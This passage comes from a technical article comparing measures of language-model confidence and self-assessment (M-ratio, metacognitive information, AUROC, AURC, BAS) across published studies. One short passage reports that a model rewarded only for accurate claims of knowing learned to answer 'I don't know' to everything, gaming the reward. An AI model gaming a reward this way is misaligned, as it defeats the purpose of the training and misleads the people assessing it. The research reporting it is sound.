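Every M-ratio is below 1, so no model's confidence reflected all the information behind its answers. The highest ratio is fairly close to 1.

DeepSeek's AUROC falls from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on deleted words, but its M-ratio barely changes, from 0.69 to 0.71. The correction matters here because it shows that AUROC fell because the deleted-word task gave the model much less evidence to work with, not because its self-assessment got worse. Mistral's M-ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.69 between the same tasks, so its self-assessment deteriorated by more than the harder task can explain.

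The table also shows the reversal mentioned in the previous section. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 versus 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 versus 0.77).

On sentiment, the three models have almost the same d′, so differences in task performance cannot explain why DeepSeek has the lowest AUROC. On deleted words, GPT-5's much higher d′ would correspond to about 92% accuracy for an unbiased observer, compared with about 73% for the other two. GPT-5's M-ratio is also higher there, but Servajean and Servajean consider the difference too uncertain to call practically significant. The models differ in more than capability, since GPT-5 reasoned before answering and DeepSeek did not.

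#### A good M-ratio with nearly useless ratings

A model can have a reasonable M-ratio and still give ratings that are not useful. An ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d′ of 0.86 on deleted words would have an AUROC of about 0.64 if it reported its confidence in fine steps. Mistral's actual AUROC was 0.55, close to chance. It used essentially two points of the five-point scale, which produced many ties. Fitting meta-d′ also involves fitting the confidence boundaries, which largely corrects for this coarseness. M-ratio therefore estimates how much information underlies the ratings, including information lost through coarse reporting, whereas AUROC measures only what a user can learn from the ratings themselves.

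#### What M-ratio does not remove

M-ratio is not completely independent of task performance. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that recent research has challenged the long-held view that neither performance nor a general tendency towards high or low confidence affects it. They also report that Rahnev compared many measures on these points in 2025 and still considered M-ratio a good default.

Rahnev proposed a similar correction for AUROC, which divides the observed value by the value that signal detection theory predicts. In the film review example, the observed AUROC is 0.62. A model that used all its evidence would rate 55% of its right answers and 11% of its wrong answers "high", which gives an AUROC of 0.72. The corrected value is 0.62/0.72, or 0.86.

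The wording of the request can also change the result. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Dai in which over 75% of the confidence values models gave on a 0–100 scale fell on three numbers. Using a 0–20 scale consistently improved the same models' efficiency.

M-ratio also needs a lot of data. On the deleted-word task, the interval for Mistral's M-ratio ran from 0.58 to 0.81 even with 10,000 sentences. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so with 1,000 sentences it would have been roughly 0.37 in each direction. Many tests of language models have fewer than 1,000 items.

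### Why the ratio fails on open questions

The most serious restriction is that M-ratio needs a task with two possible answers. Much of the evidence about scale comes from trivia questions and programming, where a model can be wrong in many ways. At least one paper has applied the ratio to such tasks anyway.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven settings of randomness, for 224,000 answers in total. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer.

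The paper's first version treated right and wrong answers as if they were the two kinds of stimulus. It reported that a Mistral model had the highest d′ but the lowest M-ratio, and that AUROC and M-ratio ranked the four models in opposite orders.

Cacioli later withdrew these rankings. When correctness takes the place of the stimulus, d′ and meta-d′ both describe how well token probability separates right answers from wrong ones, and both come from the same table of answers and confidence levels. Their ratio, the M-ratio, is therefore close to 1 by construction. According to Cacioli, its remaining variation reflects only a difference in how spread out confidence is among right and wrong answers. The M-ratios ranked the models almost exactly as a direct measure of that difference did, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

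The ratio can also stray far from 1. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,000 trivia questions in two number formats, one of which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. For arts and literature, the M-ratio was 0.61 in the less precise format and 1.54 in the other. The rankings of the four subjects by M-ratio were uncorrelated between the formats, while the ranking by AUROC stayed the same. All the d′ values were below 0.9, and dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies errors. The same could happen on a genuine two-choice task if a model performed only slightly better than chance.

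### Metacognitive information

For the second version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli replaced M-ratio with a measure from information theory that Peter Dayan had introduced in 2023. Metacognitive information is the amount by which confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness, as a share of the total uncertainty:

metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of correctness, a measure of how unpredictable it is. For a model with accuracy a, it is

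H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

This equals 1 bit at 50% accuracy and 0 at 0% or 100%. The numerator is the entropy that disappears, on average, once we know the confidence:

I(correct; confidence) = H(a) − Σₖ (nₖ/N) × H(accuracyₖ)

where nₖ is the number of answers in the k-th confidence group and accuracyₖ is the share of them that are right. The measure is 0 if every group has the same accuracy, and 1 if confidence completely separates right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't need two-choice questions or normal curves.

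The baseline from the first section was right on 60% of its higher-confidence answers and 40% of the others. The entropy of correctness is 1 bit before we know the confidence and 0.971 bits afterwards, so the baseline's metacognitive information is 0.029 bits.

| | Baseline | A: accuracy only | B: calibration only | C: discrimination only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive information | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.531 |

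Only model C improves, as a measure of discrimination should show. Model A's score drops slightly although its AUROC is the same as the baseline's, so dividing by the entropy does not completely remove the effect of accuracy. The measure closely resembles the Brier skill score after perfect recalibration, with entropy in place of a(1 − a).

Like resolution, metacognitive information comes out too high in small samples. With 100 answers, half of them correct, split into eight confidence groups, a model with no discrimination would score about 0.05 on average, more than the baseline. Cacioli corrected for this by shuffling the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracting the score that remained by chance.

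### A scorer that missed right answers

The second version reported that the models' ranking by metacognitive information was the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. This would have meant that self-assessment got worse as capability rose, but the result depended heavily on how the researcher had marked the answers.

A grading program accepted an answer if it matched an entry on a list of correct answers or was spelled almost the same way. It often rejected right answers that were part of a longer sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" instead of "Canberra". Because some models write longer answers than others, the program graded them unequally. In a check against 1,200 human judgements, it missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's.

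Even if such errors were unrelated to confidence, they could make identical models appear different. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of 0.80. If a scorer marks 26% of the first model's right answers as wrong, and 53% of the second's, their measured accuracies would be 59% and 38%, and their measured AUROCs about 0.65 and 0.60.

For the third version, dated 30 July 2026, Cacioli changed the program to accept any answer that contained an entry from the list. Agreement with human judges rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and measured accuracy rose for every model, by 2.7 to 13.3 percentage points. Mistral's accuracy rose the most, but its metacognitive information fell from 0.328 to 0.206. Unlike in the example of the identical models, the scoring errors had made its confidence look better. This implies that Mistral tended to be less confident in the right answers the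 program had missed than in those it had accepted, so part of its apparent self-assessment was an ability to predict the scorer's mistakes.

The corrected results are as follows.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B, base | 0.478 | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.560 | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
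| Llama 3, 8B, assistant | 0.584 | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.627 | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared (0.00) on Natural Questions. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence, because a third of all possible orderings would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative. Cacioli no longer claims that more accurate models have less informative confidence.

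On TriviaQA, the highest score among the four models was about twice the lowest, a difference well outside the margins of error. All four scored lowest on science and technology. Metacognitive information ranked the models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions, so correcting for accuracy did not change the ranking.

In another experiment in the paper, Cacioli changed accuracy within each model by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, accuracy fell, but metacognitive information stayed almost the same for three of the four models, varying by no more than 0.027. For the base version of Llama, it rose noticeably as accuracy fell. Accuracy can therefore change without a matching change in self-assessment, at least when the cause is randomness in the answers rather than a lack of knowledge.

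These results are also provisional. A further check covered 630 answers from seven models. Of the answers that the improved program still rejected, 18.4% were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

Readers may still find the withdrawn results in other publications. Liu and colleagues' survey, for example, cites the opposite rankings by AUROC and M-ratio as a reason to prefer models with high M-ratios. It also repeats the conclusion that assistant training may harm metacognitive efficiency in science. That conclusion came from comparing the two Llama models' M-ratios on open questions, which have been withdrawn and so cannot support it. In the corrected figures, the assistant version still scored lower than the base version on science (0.140 against 0.256), but it scored higher on sports and popular culture, and the figures come from a single pair of models.

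### Three sizes of Qwen, before and after training

Servajean and Servajean compared three models from three developers, and Cacioli's four models were all about the same size, so these studies do not show how self-assessment changes with scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing sizes, with three models from the Qwen2.5 family.

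The researchers asked each model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer to that question. They then compared the "yes" answers on questions the model got right with those on questions it got wrong:

type-2 d′ = z(share of "yes" when right) − z(share of "yes" when wrong)

They also calculated AUROC from the probability the model gave to "yes". In the table, "before" and "after" mean before and after training with a method called ESMA.

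| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | Type-2 d′, before | Type-2 d′, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.672 | 0.751 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 3B | 0.357 | 0.512 | 0.601 | 0.755 | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| 7B | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.676 | 0.747 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Before training, type-2 d′ rises with size, and Park and colleagues conclude that metacognitive ability does too. AUROC does not support this conclusion, because it is almost the same for the smallest and largest models. If confidence were normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, the AUROC values would correspond to type-2 d′ values of about 0.63, 0.36 and 0.65. The smallest model's probabilities were about as informative as the largest model's, but its yes-or-no answers conveyed much less of that information. It answered "yes" for 58% of the questions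 it got right and 50% of those it got wrong, compared with 48% and 24% for the largest model.

#### Which measures correct for what

Type-2 d′ reduces the effect of a general tendency to say "yes", which makes it useful for comparing commercial models. Gemini 3 Flash was right about whether it knew the answer on 91% of the questions, more often than GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it answered 93% of the questions correctly and said "yes" to 96%, so most of that 91% required no self-assessment. Its published rates imply that it claimed to know the answer to about 88% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 53% for Claude. Its type-2 d′ was 0.68, compared with 0.95 for Claude and 0.94 for GPT-5.2.

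Despite its name, type-2 d′ does not correct for task performance the way M-ratio does. The next table compares two ideal observers on a two-choice task. Both use all their evidence, and both report high confidence in about half of their answers.

| Measure | Observer with d′ of 1 | Observer with d′ of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Type-2 d′ | 0.62 | 1.30 |
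| Metacognitive information | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 |

Type-2 d′ doubles and metacognitive information more than triples, even though the two observers use their evidence equally well. Metacognitive information adjusts for how many answers are right, but not for how much evidence supports them. Only M-ratio adjusts for the evidence, and it does not work on trivia questions. A rise in type-2 d′ between small and large models is therefore as ambiguous as a rise in AUROC.

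#### What the training changed

ESMA makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its parameters. Every copy answers the trivia questions and says whether it knows the answer to each one. It gets one point for a right answer and another if its claim to know or not know was accurate. The method then moves the original model's parameters towards those of the copies with the most points, and repeats the process.

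The smallest model's gain in discrimination is among the clearest in this literature. Its AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.751 while its accuracy fell by one percentage point, so higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement. The two larger models' gains are harder to interpret because their accuracy also rose, by 10 and 16 points. After training, all three models had an AUROC of about 0.75, although the largest was 19 percentage points more accurate than the smallest. Across these three sizes, training affected discrimination much more than size did.

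Park and colleagues also tested the two parts of the reward separately on the smallest model. Rewarding only right answers raised type-2 d′ from 0.20 to just 0.24. Rewarding only accurate claims led the model to answer "I don't know" to every question, since that made its claims about not knowing always accurate. A slower version of this training raised type-2 d′ to 0.65 but lowered accuracy from 43% to 36%.

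A comparison method that trained the models for calibration brought ECE below 0.08 at every size but raised AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.04, at most about half the gain from ESMA.

Another experiment tested whether the trained model was only recognising familiar topics. Park and colleagues taught the smallest model facts about invented events, after which it answered about half of the questions on them correctly. They then gave it the ESMA training on ordinary trivia, without asking whether it knew the invented facts. Its type-2 d′ on those facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy stayed about the same. The invented events could not have been in the model's original training data, so its confidence must have reflected something about what it had recently learned. The gain was smaller than on ordinary trivia, where type-2 d′ reached 0.93.

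## Selective answering and decisions with costly errors

A fourth position in the debate is that self-assessment should be judged by its practical use. If a model declines the tasks it is likely to fail, or hands them to a person, good confidence estimates should reduce harmful errors. Measuring that reduction is closer to practice than measuring ECE or AUROC, but the result still depends on accuracy, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors to begin with.

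### How AURC summarises a risk–coverage curve

To draw a risk–coverage curve, a researcher accepts the answers one at a time, from most to least confident, and after each one records the coverage and the risk (the error rate among the accepted answers). Suppose a model's five answers, in that order, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
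| 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

AURC is the average height of the curve, here 0.20. If the model had ranked its two wrong answers last, its AURC would have been 0.13, the lowest possible value with three right answers out of five. Some papers calculate the area with the trapezoidal rule, which gives slightly different values.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, describe the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the foremost measure for systems that can decline to answer. But a single number cannot show where two models' curves cross. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that when curves cross, the better model may depend on how many answers the user wants. They also compare three image classifiers at a fixed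 error rate of 2%. One could answer 62% of the images and another 36%, while the third, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not meet the limit because its error rate never fell below 5%, however few images it answered.

### What accuracy alone does to AURC

Suppose a model's confidence is random. Whatever share of its answers someone accepts, they get a random selection, and the expected error rate of that selection is the model's overall error rate. Every point on the expected curve therefore has the same height:

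expected AURC with random confidence = 1 − accuracy

AURC falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, even though the model has no self-assessment. The 0.2 is better than the 0.223 of model C from the first section, which has an AUROC of 0.90 but an accuracy of 50%.

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) proposed a correction called excess AURC. It subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, which puts every wrong answer last and so has zero risk until the right answers run out. For n answers with an error rate of r, that best possible value is

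AURC* = (1/n) Σᵢ i/(n(1 − r) + i), for i from 1 to nr

or about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) in a large test. The subtraction removes the errors that no ranking could have avoided, but not the whole effect of accuracy. With random confidence, excess AURC still falls from 0.347 at 50% accuracy to 0.179 at 80%.

Cattelan and Silva's normalised AURC also divides by the distance between a random ranking and a perfect one:

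normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC*)/(r − AURC*)

Random confidence now scores 1 and perfect ranking scores 0 at any accuracy.

#### Errors at the top of the ranking

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) raise another objection to AURC, that it gives too much weight to the most confident errors. If 100 answers are ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds 0.052 to AURC, while an error in fiftieth place adds only 0.007. This weighting can make AURC and AUROC rank two models in opposite orders. A model whose only two errors are in first and last place has an AUROC of 0.50 and an AURC of 0.052. If the two errors are in fortieth and forty-first place, AUROC is worse, at 0.40, but AURC is better, at 0.018.

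Their alternative divides the accepted errors by the number of all answers, including those the model declined:

generalised risk(t) = wrong answers with confidence of at least t / N

The area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage is called AUGRC. An error in first place now counts about twice as much as one in fiftieth place, instead of seven times as much. AUGRC is also the probability that, when we draw two answers at random, the first is wrong and ranks above the second. With accuracy a, this gives

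AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − a)²

Replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of 13 methods of measuring confidence on five of six datasets. Traub and colleagues want AUGRC to reward accuracy rather than correct for it, because a system can prevent undetected errors either by catching errors or by not making them.

The table shows these measures for models from the first section, with tied answers in random order. Model B matches the baseline throughout.

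| Measure (lower is better) | Random confidence, 50% right | Random confidence, 80% right | Baseline | A: accuracy only | C: discrimination only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.431 | 0.158 | 0.223 |
| Excess AURC | 0.347 | 0.179 | 0.277 | 0.136 | 0.069 |
| Normalised AURC | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| AUGRC | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.225 | 0.084 | 0.150 |
| Normalised AUGRC | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

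Model A beats model C on AURC and AUGRC because it makes fewer errors. Normalised AURC removes most of model A's gain over the baseline. Normalising AUGRC in the same way removes all of it, but the result equals 2 × (1 − AUROC). It therefore gives no information beyond AUROC and, like AUROC, depends on the evidence and the mix of tasks.

#### The Mistral models again

The normalisation changes how we should read some of the evidence for improvement with size. Wu and colleagues found that AURC fell with each increase in size among three Mistral models on all three tests. The trend is less uniform in the approximate normalised values, calculated from the published accuracy and AURC.

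| Test | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| AIME | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| MedQA | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

On SimpleQA, the small model ranked its answers no better than chance, and the large model did no visibly better than the medium one. The AIME figures are rough because the set has only 60 problems. On MedQA, the large model's advantage looks much bigger than in plain AURC, where its lower accuracy hid most of it. However, that accuracy was unexpectedly low for the model's size, and any fault that made it fail in easily recognisable ways would also improve its normalised AURC.

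### What recalibration cannot change

If a model's confidence is too high, a researcher can convert its scores to more accurate values. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Jianru Shen proves that the risk–coverage curve and AUROC stay the same if the conversion keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

If a conversion g always turns a higher confidence into a higher value, the answers with a converted confidence of at least g(t) are exactly those with an original confidence of at least t. Thresholds on either scale can therefore select the same sets of answers. Coverage and risk depend only on which answers are selected, so the conversion does not change the combinations of coverage and risk available to a user.

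Platt scaling preserved the order of the confidence scores in all 22 combinations of model and test that Shen studied. Isotonic regression did not fully preserve it because it merged some different scores into one value. This reduced the average number of distinct values from 20.2 to 5.3, leaving fewer thresholds to choose from.

Other adjustments can improve the curve. Cattelan and Silva rescaled the raw outputs of 84 image classifiers separately for each image, which changes how confident a classifier is about one image relative to another. EfficientNet-V2-XL could then answer 55% of the images with a 2% error rate, which it could not reach at any coverage before the adjustment. Once each classifier had its best adjustment, its selective answering performance depended almost entirely on its accuracy. A strong model's poor curve may therefore reflect how researchers measured its confidence,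 and differences between models may shrink when each model uses its best confidence measure.

#### Certified thresholds

A low error rate on past answers could be luck, so Shen also looked for thresholds with a guarantee. For each possible threshold, the method counts the errors among the accepted answers to 200 questions and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It picks the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the user's maximum risk. Because it tries many thresholds, it makes each limit more conservative, so that the limit for the chosen threshold holds with 95% confidence.

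At a maximum risk of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations qualified.

| Model and test | Error rate, all answers | Share answered | Error rate, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B, ARC | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, ARC | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

Self-assessment contributed little to the two ARC results, because both models were already well below the 20% limit without declining any questions. Selection brought a model from above the limit to below it only on TruthfulQA, where the model had to decline more than half of the questions. In one case, it stated 90% confidence in a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence. Platt scaling lowered this to 69.6%, just below the threshold of 70.2%, so the system passed the question to a person.

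No combination qualified at a maximum risk of 10%, partly because 200 questions are too few. With 20 possible thresholds, even a threshold with no errors would need at least 57 accepted answers to qualify. Failing to qualify therefore doesn't prove that a model is unsafe at that level of risk.

A threshold chosen on one task may also fail on another. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating confidence separately for each task reduced the excess for the largest Gemma model from 12.6 points to 0.9, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama stayed about 30 points over. Its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so by the theorem recalibration could not help.

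### Coding contracts with a price for failure

In these tests, a researcher chooses the threshold. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues let each model decide whether to accept or decline nine programming contracts, offered one after another. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model stated its chance of success with each decision and could see its earlier contracts, results and total profit.

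The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable, can form 2⁹ = 512 different sequences, and the researchers used each sequence once, so every model could solve exactly half of the tasks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the set was built, so the researchers replaced the tasks on which those two models' results differed from the earlier models' results.

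This design removes differences in accuracy, which affect most other comparisons in this debate. However, a model could do well by identifying which tasks are hard for language models in general, so the design tells us little about whether a model can predict its own particular strengths.

Accepting every contract gives an expected profit of zero, as does declining every contract. Because half the tasks are solvable,

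expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

The maximum profit is $0.50 per contract. The shares of solvable and unsolvable tasks that a model accepts are also the coordinates of a point on its ROC curve, so profit depends both on the curve and on where the model operates on it. For example, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 would earn $0.04 per contract if it accepted 98% of solvable tasks and 90% of unsolvable ones. If it became more cautious and accepted 65% of solvable tasks and 35% of unsolvable ones, it would earn $0.15 with the same AUROC.

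Similarly, in the experiment, profits rose considerably with experience for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, while their AUROC increased only slightly. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, as a perfect predictor would, although its AUROC had not improved. GPT-4.1 improved its AUROC a little but kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned almost nothing.

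The models' stated chances of success fell much less than their acceptance rates, and stayed above 50% on average for every model despite repeated failures. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. They found that the models mostly accepted contracts only when their stated confidence was above some threshold, and used these thresholds to estimate how heavily each model weighted losses relative to gains. For example, a model with no profit so far that requires 70% confidence behaves as if losing $1 were 2.3 times as bad as gaining $1 is good, since 0.7 × 1 = 0.3 × 2.33. Because many of the stated chances lie near the threshold, a small drop in confidence can make a model decline many contracts.

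The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated confidence, but they were not the best possible because that confidence was too high. More capable models tended to learn better from experience, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Higher profit in a more capable model is therefore evidence of better decisions, but it may come from greater caution rather than a better ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

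### A score that covers every level of risk

A contract with equal gains and losses represents only one attitude to risk, while BAS, the score that Wu and colleagues introduced, averages over many. For a user who wants an answer only when its probability of being right is at least t, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). This penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5 and 9 when t is 0.9. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

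The model answers whenever its stated confidence, s, is at least t. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives

score for a right answer = s

score for a wrong answer = s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer costs 0.32 at 60% confidence, 1.40 at 90% and 3.62 at 99%. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

This is highest when s equals p, so the score rewards honest confidence, as the Brier score does. But its penalty for a confident error is unlimited, unlike the Brier score's.

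BAS can distinguish between models that score similarly on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had similar accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%), ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74), but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave confidence close to 100% on more of its wrong answers.

Accuracy also affects BAS directly. A model that always states its own overall accuracy, a, has no discrimination and scores a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a). This score rises from 0.153 at 50% accuracy to 0.478 at 80%. The baseline scores 0.01, model B 0.16 and model C 0.22, while model A, which gained only accuracy, again scores highest at 0.47. Subtracting the score each model would get by always stating its overall accuracy leaves −0.14 for the baseline, about zero for model A, 0.01 for model B and 0.07 for model C. Accuracy may therefore account for a large part of the improvement in BAS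 with model size that Wu and colleagues report.

Recalibration can improve BAS even when a model's confidence barely discriminates between correct and incorrect answers. Isotonic regression raised Llama's score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to 0.024. A model that stated 19.4% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.020, so the recalibrated confidence was hardly more useful than a constant. Nearly all of the improvement came from the model no longer being confidently wrong.

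### Counting abstentions

Researchers can also count how often a model declines to answer, without measuring its confidence. In 2024, a group led by Lexin Zhou reported in *Nature* that larger models declined fewer questions than smaller ones. When larger models did not answer correctly, they were also more likely to have given a wrong answer than to have declined, compared with smaller models. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, but later tests count abstentions in similar ways.

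Rising accuracy can produce part of this pattern. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. Its successor correctly answers 20 of the declined questions and otherwise responds the same way. The share of wrong answers among the questions not answered correctly rises from 33% to 50%, although both models give 20 wrong answers. The error rate on attempted questions falls from 33% to 25%.

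Many benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) instead penalises wrong answers on factual questions as much as it rewards right ones:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (right − wrong)/all questions

The index ranges from −100, for a model that answers every question incorrectly, to 100, for one that answers every question correctly. A model scores 0 if it declines every question, or if it answers them all and gets half right. Because the index deducts one point for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If the penalty were w points, this threshold would be w/(1 + w).

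The next table shows how the four example models would score if they answered whenever their stated confidence was above 50%, and if each used its best threshold instead.

| | Baseline | A: accuracy only | B: calibration only | C: discrimination only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following stated confidence | 0 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| With the best threshold | 10 | 60 | 10 | 40 |

Model A gets the best score without declining any questions. Model C would also answer every question, because it never states less than 60% confidence, so its excellent discrimination goes unused. A leaderboard based on this index cannot distinguish a more knowledgeable model from one that is better at declining questions it would probably get wrong, unless it also reports accuracy and how often each model declined.

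Wu and colleagues also describe AbstentionBench, a benchmark that includes questions with missing information, false premises or outdated facts. Additional training for reasoning could make models worse at abstaining on that test. But declining an unanswerable question requires a model to detect a fault in the question, which is different from predicting whether it can solve a well-posed one.

### Ranking or meaningful numbers

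Model C's result on the index illustrates a dispute about whether the order of the confidence values matters more in self-assessment than the values themselves. Del and colleagues chose AUROC for their 2026 study of reasoning models because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and their other measure, agreement between repeated answers, isn't naturally a probability. They argue that ECE and the Brier score would penalise such measures for their scale even when they ranked the answers well.

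Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue for reporting calibration, which they consider easier to interpret and more useful for deployment than AUROC. AUROC doesn't measure overconfidence, which can lead people who see the confidence values to trust the model too much. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right answers that sound hesitant. They also support scoring rules that penalise a confident error more than an "I don't know".

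Both sides are right about different uses.

| Use of confidence | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Checking the least confident tenth of a batch of answers | Good order |
| Setting a threshold for one repeated task | Good order and a marked sample of past answers |
| Showing a percentage to a user | Meaningful numbers, and good order if the percentage is to identify doubtful answers |
| Weighing costs that differ from case to case | Good order and meaningful numbers |
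| Letting a model decide for itself whether to attempt a task | Good order and either meaningful numbers or a threshold learned from experience |

Shen's theorem supports Del and colleagues in one respect. A researcher with examples marked right or wrong can often correct the confidence scores, but ranking the answers better takes new information. Del and colleagues obtained such information by combining stated confidence with agreement between answers. With two samples per question, average AUROC in mathematics was 0.734 for stated confidence alone and 0.842 for the combination. Rescaling the confidence scores without changing their order could not have produced this gain.

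Each repair may work only for the model and task that supplied the examples. In 14 of Shen's combinations, a single temperature for all models and tasks left an average ECE of 0.157. Fitting one temperature per task hardly helped (0.155), while fitting one for each pair of model and task reduced the error to 0.072. A company that uses a model for one task can collect those examples, but a person who asks a general-purpose assistant an unusual question has to rely on the model's stated confidence.

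## How to compare models of different sizes

To settle the dispute, a study would have to measure accuracy, calibration and discrimination separately while letting each one vary. The research described so far does parts of this. The six steps below combine those parts, and each step can introduce its own error.

### Step 1: Change only the size

The models should come from one family, with the same post-training and limit on reasoning. They should get the same tasks and prompt, and state their confidence in the same format. Otherwise, the developer's methods or the wording could produce differences that look like effects of size. Mixing families could also make opposite trends cancel out, like those among image classifiers.

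Identical instructions don't work equally well at every size, though. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored a request to express uncertainty, so a study should report how many replies were unusable and repeat the test with other wordings. A single model family also contains few sizes. If size had no effect on AUROC, the scores of three models would still rank in order of size by chance one time in six, and those of five models one time in 120.

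### Step 2: Report the parts separately

For each model, researchers should report accuracy, mean confidence, ECE, the three Brier components, AUROC within each task set and the full risk–coverage curve. Mean confidence shows whether ECE fell because confidence changed or because accuracy rose. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, which gives guidance for medical AI, also describes combined scores as less informative than separate results for discrimination and calibration. Medical researchers have often left out calibration, which was not reported in 53 of the 78 articles examined in a review, *External validation of multivariable prediction models*.

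Calculating AUROC within each task set avoids the inflation that comes from pooling easy and hard sets, but the values are unreliable when the sets are small. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, simulated 40 hospitals with 200 patients each, about 15% of whom had the outcome. The typical error in a hospital's AUROC was 0.047. The researchers reduced it to 0.028 by estimating each hospital's calibration partly from the other hospitals and calculating the AUROC implied by that calibration. However, this method made unusual hospitals look more average than they were, and it could do the same to an unusual subject in a test of language models.

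Risk–coverage curves should compare models at the same share of answers declined. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* points out that two models may keep very different numbers of answers at the same confidence threshold.

Some papers instead use the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of flagged answers that are wrong against the share of wrong answers that are flagged. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that this area can grow either because a model detects its errors better or because it makes more of them. Confidence values assigned at random would give an area of about 0.5 for a model that is wrong half the time and about 0.05 for one that is wrong 5% of the time.

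### Step 3: Match accuracy

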